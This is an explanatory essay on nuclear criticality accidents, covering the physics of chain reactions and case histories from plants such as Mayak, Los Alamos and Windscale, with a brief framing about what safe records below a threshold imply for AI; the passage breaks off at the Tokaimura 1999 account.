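# Criticality accidents in nuclear work, and what a safe record below a threshold can show about AI

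## Chain reactions and why the danger begins at a threshold

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen wherever people process, move or experiment with fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, whose nuclei can sustain a chain reaction by splitting. If too much of this material comes together, or an otherwise safe amount does so in the wrong shape or surroundings, it gives off a burst of neutrons and gamma rays that can kill a person standing beside it. The first criticality accidents happened at Los Alamos in 1945. The most recent one on record was in 1999, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a short paper from American criticality safety specialists.

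Criticality accidents matter outside nuclear work because the danger starts at a sharp physical threshold, and a plant can run for years below it without hurting anyone. AI developers also accumulate records of safe operation, and people disagree about what those records show about more capable systems. The nuclear case is easier to study because physicists understand the threshold and can calculate where it lies. Nobody knows where a comparable threshold for AI would lie, or whether there is one.

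A criticality accident releases far less energy than a nuclear explosion. A bomb drives its material far past the threshold and holds it there long enough for a large energy release, and material in a plant does not fall into that arrangement by chance. An accident of 10^17 fissions, a fairly ordinary size, releases about 3 megajoules, enough to warm 50 litres of water by about 14 degrees. Yet the NCSD Education Committee puts the radiation dose one foot away at about 200 gray, and a dose of several gray can kill. In processing plants, the people who died were within about a metre of the vessel, and serious but survivable exposures occurred up to about five metres away.

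Accidents in research reactors have caused more mechanical damage. In 1961, a burst in SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho, set off a steam explosion that killed its crew of three. But that explosion needed a core full of hot metal plates and water.

### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases 2.5 new neutrons on average; plutonium-239 releases about 3. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing a fission, or escape from the material. The key quantity is the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

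*Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), the notes for a Los Alamos training course, gives an example that starts with 100 neutrons in a piece of uranium. Half escape, and uranium nuclei absorb the other 50. Four in five absorptions cause a fission, and each fission releases an average of 2.5 neutrons, so the 40 fissions produce 100 new neutrons and k is exactly 1. If the uranium is rearranged so that only 40 neutrons escape, the nuclei absorb 60, and 48 of those absorptions cause a fission. The next generation then has 120 neutrons, so this modest drop in leakage raises k to 1.2.

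Repetition turns such differences into something drastic. Starting again from 100 neutrons, the population after n generations is 100 × kⁿ:

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 100 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 100 | 259 |
| 15 | 21 | 100 | 418 |
| 20 | 12 | 100 | 673 |

With k below 1, the system is subcritical and every chain dies out. At 1 it is critical, and above 1 it is supercritical. The growth over twenty generations does not look alarming even in the last column, but generations pass quickly. In a watery solution, a generation lasts at most about a thousandth of a second, and in solid metal it can be as short as a hundred-millionth. Schlesser calculates that in the slow case, with k = 1.1 and counting only neutrons that appear immediately, the population grows 22,000-fold in a tenth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in two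 tenths, which is too fast for anyone to react.

### Why there is no single critical mass

A critical mass is the amount of material that brings k to 1. That amount depends on almost everything about the arrangement, so no single number applies to every case.

A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal (93% uranium-235) becomes critical at about 50 kg. A smaller sphere has more surface for its volume, so too many neutrons escape. Surrounding the metal with a thick layer of water lowers the critical mass to about 25 kg, because the water scatters some of the escaping neutrons back. Floodwater can act as a reflector in this way, and even a worker's hands have some effect. As a rule of thumb, full reflection halves the critical mass, which corresponds to raising k by about a quarter. In one of Schlesser's examples, a sphere sits safely on a bench at k = 0.8 and reaches 1.0 when someone mistakenly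 encloses it in a thick metal shell.

Water inside the material has a much larger effect. Neutrons leave a fission at high speed and slow down when they bounce off light nuclei such as hydrogen. A slowed neutron is roughly a hundred times more likely than a fast one to be absorbed when it meets a uranium-235 nucleus. Mixed with water in the right proportion, 1.6 kg of uranium-235 can be critical with nothing around it, and 800 grams can be critical with a water reflector, about a thirtieth of what the metal needs in each case.

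Adding water to uranium can raise or lower its critical mass, depending on the concentration. A little water added to solid uranium pushes the atoms apart and slightly raises the critical mass. More water slows the neutrons and lowers the critical mass, which reaches its minimum near 50 grams of uranium-235 per litre. With further dilution, the hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons and the critical mass rises again, until below about 11 grams per litre no quantity of solution can become critical. So diluting a rich solution or letting a weak one evaporate can make it more dangerous.

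Shape also affects whether material is critical. By Schlesser's figures, 5.5 kg of plutonium surrounded by water is critical as a ball about the size of a baseball, but has a k below 0.1 when drawn out into a rod one centimetre thick and nearly four metres long. Engineers use this effect when they build narrow columns and flat tanks with a "favourable geometry", from which so many neutrons escape that the intended contents cannot become critical. The liquid loses this protection if someone pours it into a bucket. Even in the original vessels the protection is incomplete, because neutrons cross between them, and enough narrow columns standing close together can be critical as a group.

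An accident at an Idaho waste tank shows how much shape can matter. In October 1959 the tank went critical with about 800 litres of uranium solution spread along its bottom. McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000), in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, the standard account of the subject, estimate that the solution held 30.9 kg of uranium-235. A sphere of the same solution would have needed only about 1.2 kg to go critical. At the low end of their list by mass, a vessel at the Soviet plant of Mayak went critical in 1953 with 0.81 kg of plutonium. A worker who knew only the mass in a vessel would therefore have known rather little about the danger. Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL Emergency Responders* (2012) gives even firefighters separate precautions for moderators (materials that slow neutrons), reflectors, shape, neighbouring material and mass.

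McLaughlin and colleagues made simple reconstructions of 21 plant accidents, using the reported contents and the shape of each vessel, and compared them with measured conditions for criticality. They judged 18 to be in credible agreement, and partial reflection or uncertainty about the mass could account for the other three. These estimates are rough, and the records do not allow more precise ones, but they suggest that someone who had known what was in the vessels could have predicted that they would go critical.

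### Delayed and prompt critical

Nearly all neutrons appear at the moment of fission. A small fraction, 0.7% for uranium-235 and 0.3% for plutonium-239, come later, from the radioactive decay of fission fragments such as bromine-87, which has a half-life of 55 seconds. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable.

When k for a uranium system is just above 1, the prompt neutrons alone fall slightly short of sustaining the reaction, so the power can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appear. At k = 1.001, the power takes about 86 seconds to rise by a factor of 2.7, which is slow enough for an operator to correct easily. Once k passes about 1.007, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and its growth no longer depends on the delayed ones. At k = 1.017, the neutron population rises 22,000-fold in one second, even in a slow, watery system.

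A system at k = 1 is called delayed critical because it needs the late neutrons to sustain its chain reaction. It is prompt critical when it no longer needs them. Reactivity is the distance from delayed critical, and physicists measure it in dollars and cents. One dollar is the gap between delayed and prompt critical, and a cent is a hundredth of that. A uranium system at k = 1.001 is about 14 cents above delayed critical.

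A very small physical change can add a dollar of reactivity. On 1 February 1956, experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee were working with a uranium solution in a tank 76 cm across and only 13 cm deep. In a vessel this wide and shallow, k is extremely sensitive to the depth of the liquid, and McLaughlin and colleagues give the difference between delayed and prompt critical as 1 mm. The solution was at first about 100 millilitres short of the critical volume, or roughly a fifth of a millimetre in depth.

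The experimenters added a little more solution, and the power began to rise slowly, with a 30-second period. When they switched the system to drain, the power rose faster because leftover air pressure was still pushing solution into the tank. The safety system then dropped a sheet of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, to stop the reaction. The sheet was slightly bent at the bottom, and it probably triggered the burst by making waves that met and heaped the liquid into a deeper shape. Reactivity rose to about two dollars above prompt critical, and the burst threw a considerable volume of solution out of the tank. This happened even though the experimenters had done much of what they should have done, including shutting down. No one received more than a trivial radiation dose.

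Accidents seem to go past prompt critical less reliably than Schlesser's course notes suggest. Schlesser treats it as almost inevitable, reasoning that a mistake can easily change k by 0.2 and the gap between critical and prompt critical is only 0.007. But McLaughlin and colleagues list seven of the 22 plant accidents as having no initial power spike, which they take as the sign of a slow excursion (an excursion is the burst, or series of bursts, of fission in an accident). Liquids often arrive gradually, and k then rises slowly past 1.

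The behavior of a solution does not change abruptly at prompt critical, which is 100 cents of reactivity, either. In the French CRAC and SILENE experiments, which produced deliberate bursts, there was no significant difference between the power histories of excursions that peaked at 90 cents and at 110 cents. The spike disappeared only at about 50 cents or less. The relevant threshold for when the danger begins is k = 1.

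### How a burst ends

This growth cannot last long, because the energy it releases undoes the conditions that made it possible. Metal expands as it heats, which spreads its atoms apart and lets more neutrons escape. A solution also expands as it heats, and the fission fragments split water molecules, forming tiny gas bubbles. In stronger bursts the liquid may boil. Measurements on one small American solution reactor showed that each degree of warming removed about 2 cents of reactivity.

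In the simplest model, reactivity falls in proportion to the energy released so far:

Δk(t) = Δk₀ − bE(t)

Here Δk₀ is the initial excess, E(t) is the energy released up to time t, and b depends on the material and its arrangement. For a fast burst in metal, we can measure the excess from prompt critical and ignore the delayed neutrons. Power rises until the released energy has cancelled the excess, at E = Δk₀/b. Fission is fastest at that point, so the material keeps releasing energy until the system is about as far below prompt critical as it began above it. The spike releases 2Δk₀/b in total.

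A burst that starts at 1.20 dollars therefore leaves the system near 80 cents. That is below prompt critical but still well above delayed critical, so the first spike does not necessarily end the accident. The reaction can settle to a lower, steadier power. In a solution, the bubbles rise and escape, reactivity recovers, and another pulse follows after perhaps ten or twenty seconds. The 1999 accident in Japan lasted nearly twenty hours before workers stopped it.

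The self-correction is gentle only up to a point. Godiva was a bare sphere of uranium metal that Los Alamos used to make controlled bursts. From 4 or 5 cents above prompt critical, the metal heated faster than it could expand, and shock began to damage the structure at 10 or 11 cents, a margin of less than 0.001 in k.

### What stays out of sight below the threshold

Until k reaches 1, the chain reaction does practically no additional harm to people near the vessel. Fissile material is always radioactive, and workers need protection from that, but the ordinary radiation comes at rates that plants can plan for. An accident log records harm, so it would be blank at both k = 0.5 and k = 0.95.

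Suppose a deposit builds up in a vessel and raises k by 0.01 each month, starting from 0.90. For nine months there is no accident, and a manager could point to a lengthening safe record. In the tenth month the vessel becomes critical. The record was accurate the whole time, even though the safety margin was shrinking. McLaughlin and colleagues link several real accidents to fissile material that had been lost in the equipment, sometimes too slowly for the accounting methods of the day to detect.

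The chains in the vessel did grow longer over those nine months as k rose, though, and a neutron detector with a suitable source could have picked that up. Whether people get any warning before a threshold therefore depends on what they measure. Counting injuries is about the least sensitive measurement available, because the count responds to k only after k has passed 1.

Most of the evidence on how this worked in practice comes from the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, which Los Alamos published as report LA-13638. American and Russian specialists wrote it together, adding one Japanese and 19 Russian accidents to an earlier American edition. It describes 60 events and leaves out large power reactors. Twenty-two were process accidents, which happened in plants that handle fissile material and are meant never to approach criticality. Thirteen of these were in Russia, seven in the United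 States and one each in Britain and Japan. All but one involved solutions or slurries, and together they killed nine people. The other 38 events happened in critical experiments and research reactors, where staff deliberately bring k close to 1 or past it, usually from behind shielding or at a distance. Those accidents killed 12 people.

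## Case reports from processing plants: how much warning came before each accident

Of the 22 process accidents, 18 happened in unshielded areas where people worked. Nine people died, and three survivors lost limbs. Twenty-one of the accidents involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. McLaughlin and colleagues found no accidents in storage or transport. They say this is because storage is simple and transport rules are strict.

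A few of these accidents came without warning after years of safe operation, but many did not. The table sorts 20 of the accidents by the final step that led to criticality. It leaves out the accident at Mayak in January 1958, which followed a critical experiment, and the one at Tokaimura in 1999, where the plant had been licensed on the assumption that a criticality accident was not credible. "Uneventful time" is how long the operation, or the fault behind the accident, had gone on without visible harm.

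| Route to criticality | Accident | Uneventful time beforehand | Sign available beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow accumulation | Mayak, 1957 | 2 months since a change in cleaning | None from routine gamma checks |
| | Siberia, July 1961 | 13 days since a cooling shortage | Radiation alarm 3 hours earlier |
| | Siberia, December 1963 | 8 days since last emptying | None; gauge could not detect solvent |
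| | Electrostal, 1965 | 12 days with richer uranium | Required water samples, never taken |
| | Windscale, 1970 | Months, perhaps 2 years | None known |
| | Idaho, 1978 | About a month of leakage | Several, from checks that had lapsed |
| | Novosibirsk, 1997 | 13 years | Deposit found upstream in 1996 |
| Sudden change of shape or contents | Oak Ridge, 1958 | Hours; plant was restarting | Leak seen twice that morning |
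| | Los Alamos, 1958 | 7½ years | Review had called for safer tanks |
| | Idaho, 1959 | Unknown | Broken pressure gauge |
| | Idaho, 1961 | 5 days since a long shutdown | None known |
| | Hanford, 1962 | Unknown | None known |
| | Wood River Junction, 1964 | 4 months; 8 days for the new method | Correct label on the bottle |
| | Mayak, 1968 | Unknown | Samples over the limit |
| | Siberia, 1978 | Unknown | None known |
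| Wrong estimate of mass | Mayak, 1953 | 10 months since the first tanks went in | Log showed broken limits |
| | Mayak, 1960 | Unknown | Overload known to an engineer |
| | Mayak, 1962 | Unknown | Most of a batch failed to dissolve |
| | Siberia, January 1963 | Unknown | Correct analysis on arrival |
| | Mayak, 1965 | Unknown | Correct analysis in the laboratory's book |

"Siberia" here means the Siberian Chemical Combine, a Soviet plant complex near Tomsk. Sorting the accidents takes some judgement, since plutonium had already collected at Los Alamos before a stirrer moved it. For eight of the accidents, the reports don't record how long work had gone on without incident, so those cases can't support the claim about long safe records.

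### Slow accumulation

At Mayak in 1957, workers were purifying highly enriched uranium in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that they reached into through built-in gloves. They added oxalic acid to a solution, which turned the uranium into solid particles, and then drew the liquid through a cloth filter into a 100-litre cylinder. Very little uranium was supposed to reach the cylinder. The operator kept each batch within its 800-gram limit, but nobody measured the temperature of the solution. If it was too warm, extra uranium stayed dissolved, passed through the filter and settled when the liquid cooled. It built up into a hard crust where workers could not easily see it.

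Workers also compared the uranium going into the glovebox with the uranium coming out. If the two agreed within 5%, the next batch could start. Nobody added up the differences across batches. Five percent of a full batch is 40 grams. Investigators later found 3.06 kg of uranium-235 in the cylinder, or about 3.4 kg of uranium in all. Eighty-five losses of 40 grams, each small enough to pass the check, would add up to that amount.

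Radiation staff routinely checked for a build-up with portable gamma-ray instruments and reported no rise before the accident. Since they were checking, this is good evidence that there was no obvious sign. But gamma readings from outside a glovebox are only a rough guide to how much uranium is in a vessel, and they do not measure k. Two months before the accident, the plant had switched from scraping the vessels clean to flushing them with acid, to save time and reduce contamination. McLaughlin and colleagues think this change probably contributed a good deal. The operator died 12 days after the burst.

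Vargo (1999), in *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, gives a harsher account, citing accounting errors, an unchecked filter and a lack of regular cleaning. Vargo worked from notes on a lecture by the Russian specialist V. V. Frolov and the discussion that followed. Frolov also co-wrote McLaughlin's later review, which drew on original Russian notes and interviews with people from the plants, so the review is probably more reliable where the two disagree.

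The 1970 accident at Windscale, in north-west England, is the best candidate for an accident that came without warning. It happened in a plant that recovered plutonium from scrap. A batch contained about 300 grams of plutonium, roughly half the minimum critical mass, and staff diluted it to 6 or 7 grams per litre, which is too weak to become critical in any quantity. Either the small mass or the low concentration should have been enough to make a single batch safe.

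A vacuum lifted each batch into a transfer vessel, and the liquid drained through a U-shaped pipe 7.6 metres deep, which engineers had included to stop contamination from flowing back. At some point, about 40 litres of solvent got into the vessel. The solvent was lighter than the plutonium solution, so it floated on top, and the heavier liquid standing in the pipe kept it from draining away. Plants use this kind of solvent to extract plutonium, so it picked up some from each batch that passed through, until it held more than 2 kg at 55 grams per litre.

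The solvent had decayed so much that it must have been there for months, perhaps two years. Its plutonium content may not have risen steadily, because the plant sometimes flushed the system with acid, which presumably removed some of the plutonium. The last batch probably added about 30 grams.

The vessel was also close to critical for only a few seconds at a time. Investigators built a transparent plastic copy and watched the liquids during a transfer. While solution poured in, it made a weak region through the middle of the solvent. When the pouring stopped, the liquids stayed partly mixed for a few seconds and then separated. Reactivity peaked while they were still mixed, at 10 to 15 dollars above its level after separation, or 0.03 to 0.045 in k for plutonium. A measurement made between transfers would have overstated the safety margin. The burst was small, and the two people in the plant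 received low doses.

At the Siberian plant in December 1963, the vessel had a level gauge, but it worked by electrical conduction and could not detect solvent. Engineers had expected only water-based solutions to collect there. Solvent containing 2.14 kg of uranium built up in the vessel, which staff had not emptied for eight days. The plant steam-cleaned these vessels every month, so McLaughlin and colleagues presume that the solvent accumulated fairly quickly.

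The accident at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant in October 1978 also developed gradually, but ordinary checks could have caught it. The plant dissolved used reactor fuel and extracted the uranium into a solvent. It then washed the solvent with aluminium nitrate solution to remove leftover fission products. The aluminium nitrate kept the uranium in the solvent during the wash.

For about a month, a valve leaked water into the tank where staff prepared this solution, diluting it from 0.75 to 0.08 moles per litre. Below about 0.5, the wash began to remove uranium as well. The plant sent the used wash back to the previous column, where the solvent picked the uranium up again. Uranium accumulated in this loop, and the amount in the washing column rose from slightly less than 1 kg to about 10 kg.

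An alarm on the preparation tank should have detected the weak solution, but it was out of order. A second alarm appeared on the plant's drawings, but nobody had installed it. The tank's level recorder ran out of paper on 29 September and was not refilled until after the accident on 17 October. Operators were supposed to sample the solution before transferring it, but they were using an old version of the procedure without this step. A 1974 safety analysis had identified the danger of a dilute wash, but it wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the flow to stop. One sample from 27 September contained 0.47 moles per litre, already below the level that mattered. McLaughlin and colleagues do not report when anyone saw that result.

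Before its 1997 accident, the Novosibirsk plant had a long safe record, but also a warning that it did not follow up. Workers etched fuel rods in alkali and acid, using a process that had been standard for 13 years. A little uranium dioxide came off each batch. Up to 300 times a year, workers pumped the used liquid through about 100 metres of pipe to two flat tanks. The tanks had a nominally favourable geometry, so nobody measured the uranium in the liquid or looked for deposits.

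A crust containing uranium slowly hardened at the bottom of both tanks. The tanks were also thicker inside than the 100 mm their design called for, averaging about 117 mm around the deposits and reaching 132 mm. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the tanks bulged gradually over many years, while Vargo describes a manufacturing defect. If Vargo is right, the tanks never had the safety margin their designers intended, and 13 years without an accident had not revealed this. During the 1980s, the plant had also switched from 36% to 90% enriched uranium without consulting the regulator, although the tanks were approved only for 36%.

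In 1996, staff opened a vessel upstream of the tanks and found 5.5 kg of solid deposit, about 69% of it uranium. Some of the uranium came from the older, less enriched material, so the deposit had been forming for more than ten years. This was a very clear warning from below the threshold, because uranium was settling in equipment that everyone had treated as free of deposits, and the same liquid went on to the tanks. Staff did not search the pipes or the tanks, mainly because the safety limits for that equipment did not require uranium monitoring. After the accident, workers recovered 24.4 kg of uranium from the tanks.

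### A sudden change of shape or contents

The accident at Los Alamos on 30 December 1958 is the clearest example of people relying on a safe record. The plant recovered plutonium from weak residues, which normally contained less than 0.1 gram per litre. Some of its tanks were large enough to hold a critical amount, so safety depended on procedures. About a month before the accident, the laboratory's criticality safety committee reviewed the plant. Narrow pipes were already due to replace the large tanks, but they would not be ready until the following summer. Because the procedures had worked for more than seven years, the laboratory considered them acceptable for another six to eight months.

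The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1959) published its inquiry within two months. The inquiry lists several improvements that followed the review, including better sampling of solids, more training and plans for radiation alarms, so staff were not simply complacent. But they believed this process was relatively safe because so little plutonium passed through it, and they paid less attention to how long plutonium could stay there. Accounting rules required them to balance some plutonium accounts before they processed material from others, so some plutonium sat in the plant for long periods.

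At the end of December, the plant had stopped its normal flow for an annual inventory. Its solvent had been breaking down into compounds that bind plutonium, and solids rich in these compounds had collected in two vessels. The procedures required staff to remove such solids separately and filter them, but staff washed the solids into a large tank that already held weak solutions and solvent. The inquiry estimated that the solutions contributed 97 grams of plutonium and the solids about 3.4 kg, or 35 times as much.

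Staff removed most of the water-based solution and moved the rest, with an acid rinse, to a solvent-treatment tank almost a metre across. The acid broke up an emulsion already in the tank, and the liquid separated into two layers. The bottom layer was about 330 litres of water-based solution with very little plutonium. The top layer was 160 litres of solvent containing about 3.3 kg of plutonium. It was 203 mm thick and would have become critical at 210 mm. At 203 mm, it was about 5 dollars below critical, which for plutonium corresponds to a k of about 0.985.

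At 4:35 p.m., an operator standing on a small ladder looked into the tank and switched on the stirrer. The blades forced liquid up the walls, and the solvent layer became thicker in the middle. According to later tests in a similar vessel, this could have made it critical in about one second. Within about three seconds, the stirrer had mixed the layers so well that no amount of the mixture could have been critical. The liquid was subcritical both when settled and when mixed, but it passed through a supercritical shape in between. The operator died a day and a half later.

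The seven and a half years were decent evidence that the procedures worked when staff followed them, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone washed the solids into the solvent. The plant had presumably been through earlier annual inventories without an accident, but neither account gives the amount of plutonium in the vessels then. After the accident, the laboratory began testing neutron detectors for finding abnormal deposits, which suggests that its staff thought direct measurement was feasible.

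The fuel recovery plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, had nothing like that history. It opened in March 1964 and soon had trouble with trichloroethane, a liquid it used to remove leftover solvent. Engineers had expected each charge to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. The used liquid contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium, which operators recovered by shaking the liquid with sodium carbonate in narrow bottles. This was tedious, and on 16 July a supervisor let an operator use a tank 46 cm wide instead, provided that the liquid stayed below 800 parts per million. Two operators each washed the contents of 10 to 12 bottles in the tank without trouble.

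On 23 July, workers cleaning a blocked evaporator line produced a solution with 256 grams of uranium per litre, a couple of hundred times richer than the usual weak solution. They drained it into bottles identical to those used for the weak solution and labelled them correctly. The next evening, an operator mistook one of these bottles for the weak solution and poured it into the tank, although the supervisor had already said that no washing was necessary that day. The operator died 49 hours later.

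The operators had used the tank for more than 20 safe washes, but only with weak solution. That record could not show whether they would always pick up the right bottle, or whether the tank would be safe if they picked up the wrong one. Someone would have had to compare the tank's shape with the richest solution in the building to know whether it was safe. The regulator had not approved the washing process and had not visited the plant in the 131 days since it opened.

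Engineers at other plants also underestimated the ways that solution could move. At the Idaho plant, they had looped a pipe 60 cm above a set of narrow storage tubes so that solution could not drain from them into a large waste tank. In October 1959, operators blew air through the tubes to mix their contents. One pressure gauge was broken, so they opened the valve until other signs suggested that air was flowing. The air pushed the liquid over the loop and started a siphon, which carried about 200 litres into the tank. Tanks in routine use had anti-siphon devices, but this line did not.

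The committee that investigated the April 1962 accident at Hanford, in Washington state, could not reconcile its technical findings with what witnesses told it. Most likely, plutonium solution overflowed onto the floor of an enclosure, and an operator, against orders, opened a valve that let the solution rise into another tank. As at Los Alamos, the authorities had already approved a replacement, in this case a whole new plant.

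The accident with metal ingots happened in Siberia in December 1978. Workers kept plutonium ingots in shielded containers. At these workstations each container was supposed to hold one ingot, but it had room for more than a critical mass. Managers had assumed that skilled and disciplined workers would not make such a large mistake. One operator, in a hurry, asked a colleague for help without authorisation. The colleague moved the wrong ingot, and the first operator then added more without checking what was inside. With the fourth ingot, the container held 10.68 kg and went critical. The operator survived but lost both arms up to the elbows.

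### A wrong estimate of the mass

In 1962, the Mayak plant based its safety limit on a historical average. It stored slag, sand and used crucibles from plutonium casting in cans, and had no practical way to measure the plutonium in each can. Records from earlier batches showed that plutonium made up about 1% of the weight, and staff had allowed for the usual variation around that figure. Most cans contained less than 50 grams of plutonium in about 5 kg of residue, though a few contained more than 100 grams.

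In early September, workers loaded a dissolving vessel with residue from research on a new way to make ingots from metal shavings. The residue contained 318 grams of plutonium, but only 11 grams came out in the solution, so nearly all of it was still in the vessel. Even someone who believed the 1% average should have found so low a yield odd, because a normal batch of five cans would then have contained about 250 grams. Staff loaded another 352 grams anyway. The vessel went critical on 7 September, when it held 1,324 grams, about three times the limit.

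Vargo calls the 1% figure an untested assumption. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, however, it came from measurements of past batches, and it may have been accurate for ordinary residue. But the plant applied it to residue from a new process. A longer record of ordinary batches would have made the average more precise, but no more suitable for the new residue.

In Siberia in January 1963, an analysis correctly put the uranium content of some waste at 0.18 of its mass, but a supervisor wrote this down as 18 grams per kilogram instead of 180. The process had a limit of 400 grams of uranium. Workers dissolved about 1,260 grams, believing they had 126. A later sample should have revealed the mistake, but the laboratory gave the operator the result for a different vessel, whose solution happened to be ten times weaker. The staff then used the rich solution to dissolve another rich batch.

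Vargo's version differs in some details and adds that the plant had never before received material with so much uranium. The analyst did not recognise how high the concentration was. If that is right, the plant's experience made the wrong number more believable.

A similar mistake happened at Mayak in December 1965. The laboratory measured 44% uranium in batch 1726, but when an operator telephoned for the result, someone gave the figure for batch 1826, which was 0.32%. Workers put 2.2 kg of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kg, according to McLaughlin and colleagues. Vargo gives the limit as 2 kg, which would make the violation much smaller, but both accounts agree that the vessel was overloaded.

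At Mayak in December 1960, a shift engineer knew that one vessel held too much plutonium. Repeated transfers had brought its contents to 682 grams against a limit of 400, and the engineer changed the figure in the log to 400. The plutonium was then moved to other vessels, and one of them went critical two days later.

The plant's 1953 accident was partly a record-keeping failure too. Someone moved 5 litres of plutonium solution into a tank without writing it down, and operators who thought the tank was empty added 26 litres more. But even without the missing entry, a careful reader of the log had reason to worry, because it showed plutonium in two tanks that procedures required to be kept empty and three tanks above the 500-gram limit.

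### Signs that people saw

The most direct warning came in Siberia in July 1961, when a very small criticality accident preceded a larger one. The plant enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas, some of which normally collected in the oil of a vacuum pump. Workers changed the oil about every 15 days, chiefly because the uranium made the pump less efficient. On 1 July, the supply of liquid nitrogen fell by half. Staff then broke procedure by no longer cooling some of the vessels meant to freeze the gas out, and much more uranium reached the oil.

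A radiation alarm sounded at 4:45 in the morning on 14 July. The officer in charge surveyed the room and found raised radiation, which fell by more than a factor of ten within about 15 minutes. Because it was fading, the officer allowed work to continue without checking the pump next door. But the radioactive products of a short burst also decay quickly, so the falling reading was weak evidence of safety. At 7:30, an operator switched on the pump, which forced oil into a central pipe and caused the second burst. The operator received about 2 gray and had mild radiation sickness. Vargo says the staff had judged the first alarm to be false.

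One night in June 1958, at about one o'clock, a supervisor at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge saw uranium solution in a glass pipe in a section that was not yet operating. An operator drained the pipe, but by five o'clock the solution was back. They traced it to a leaking valve, closed the valve and drained the pipe again. Meanwhile, solution was also leaking through another valve into a storage vessel. No one recorded any of this in the shift log, and accounts conflict over whether the supervisor told the next shift.

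That afternoon, workers filled nearby vessels with water to test them for leaks, then drained the water into a 208-litre drum. The uranium solution came out first. An operator with six years' experience stood by the drum for about 15 minutes without recognising the yellow liquid. After the burst, a prompt evacuation probably saved at least one life.

At Mayak in December 1968, the attempt to deal with a warning caused the accident. A sample from a large tank indicated 480 grams of plutonium, above the limit of 400. Further samples revealed a layer of solvent that should not have been there. The shift supervisor had two operators draw it off through a hose into a glass bottle. The solvent was dark brown, a sign of concentrated plutonium. They emptied the bottle into a 60-litre vessel whose shape made it unsafe, and the second bottle made the vessel critical.

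Everyone evacuated, but the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving the area, went back in alone, and apparently tried to move or empty the vessel. This caused a larger burst, and the supervisor died about a month later. The operator who had poured the bottles lost both legs and a hand. McLaughlin and colleagues say that at least one fatal accident happened because a supervisor was anxious to correct a process before management noticed, which fits this case. A warning can't do much good unless people know what it means and are free to report it.

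Process accidents did not generally come without warning. On a fairly generous count, someone had already seen or written down a specific warning sign before ten of the 20 accidents in the table. These were Mayak in 1953, 1960, 1962, 1965 and 1968; Oak Ridge in 1958; the Siberian accidents of 1961 and January 1963; Wood River Junction; and Novosibirsk. Including signs that required checks should have produced would add the Idaho accident of 1978 and the one at Electrostal, near Moscow, for a total of twelve.

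However, most of these signs appeared only hours or days before the accident, with Novosibirsk the main exception. At Wood River Junction, for example, a manager could not have found the bottles of rich solution a month earlier, because that solution did not yet exist.

Several accidents also happened in operations too new to have a long safe record. In January 1961, the Idaho plant had been running for five days after nearly a year's shutdown when a bubble of compressed air apparently pushed uranium solution into a wide section of a vessel. Electrostal had processed 2% enriched uranium for more than a year before it switched to 6.5%, and its accident came 12 days after the switch. One filter was missing and another was loose, and uranium oxide had been getting into the vacuum system. Staff should have sampled the system's water on every shift, but they had not sampled it since the switch.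 The plant's earlier safe record was with uranium that is much harder to make critical.

Half of the 22 process accidents happened at a site that had already had one. Mayak had seven, the Siberian complex had four and the Idaho plant had three. The earlier accidents were usually in different equipment, so staff could not have learned from them which vessel to check next, but they did show that the site's general methods could fail.

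### What case reports cannot show

These reports describe leaks, bad labels and missing samples that led to accidents, but not how often the same things happened without an accident. So we cannot tell how useful these signs would have been as warnings to someone who did not already know the outcome.

Suppose a plant has one accident in 10,000 shifts, a certain kind of leak precedes half of all accidents, and such leaks also occur on 1% of ordinary shifts. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones. Over 20,000 shifts, we would expect about 200 harmless shifts with a leak and one accident that followed a leak. An accident would be about 50 times more likely than usual after a leak, which is well worth acting on, but about 200 of every 201 leaks would be false alarms. An accident report would cover only the leak that preceded the accident, and not the 200 harmless ones.

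The review also covers only plants that had accidents. It leaves out any plant where a worker found a deposit in time and cleaned it out, and any plant whose staff followed the same procedures as Los Alamos and retired their large tanks on schedule. McLaughlin and colleagues note that many accidents occurred during non-routine work, but they warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions. Knowing what share of all work was non-routine would also help show whether such work was riskier.

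Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer, because investigators knew which valve or bottle mattered, while the operators had many others to think about. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their list of lessons is subjective, partly because the reports seldom record what the operators were thinking. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents*, a conference paper from Los Alamos, finds the descriptions too thin even for detailed physical modelling, and they contain even less about what people believed. At Windscale, investigators struggled to explain the burst even once they knew which vessel it was in. In light of that accident, McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that calculating accident probabilities for particular processes was impractical.

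The list of reported process accidents, which covers four countries, may be incomplete. Vargo cautions that the Russian part may have gaps and that the number of near accidents is unknown. The 1953 accident at Mayak nearly went unrecorded. The two operators saw the solution foam and felt that the tank was hot, but they had no training in criticality and did not realise what had happened. They diluted the solution, divided it between other tanks and finished their shift without telling anyone. The plant began to investigate two days later, when one of them became seriously ill.

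## Tokaimura 1999: an accident judged not credible

On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, a village 120 km north-east of Tokyo, poured enough uranium solution into a wide tank to start a chain reaction that lasted nearly twenty hours. Two of the three workers died. The company, JCO, had handled about the same amount of uranium without trouble in 1995 and 1996, but in a different vessel. The workers later gave this record as a reason they had thought the job was safe.

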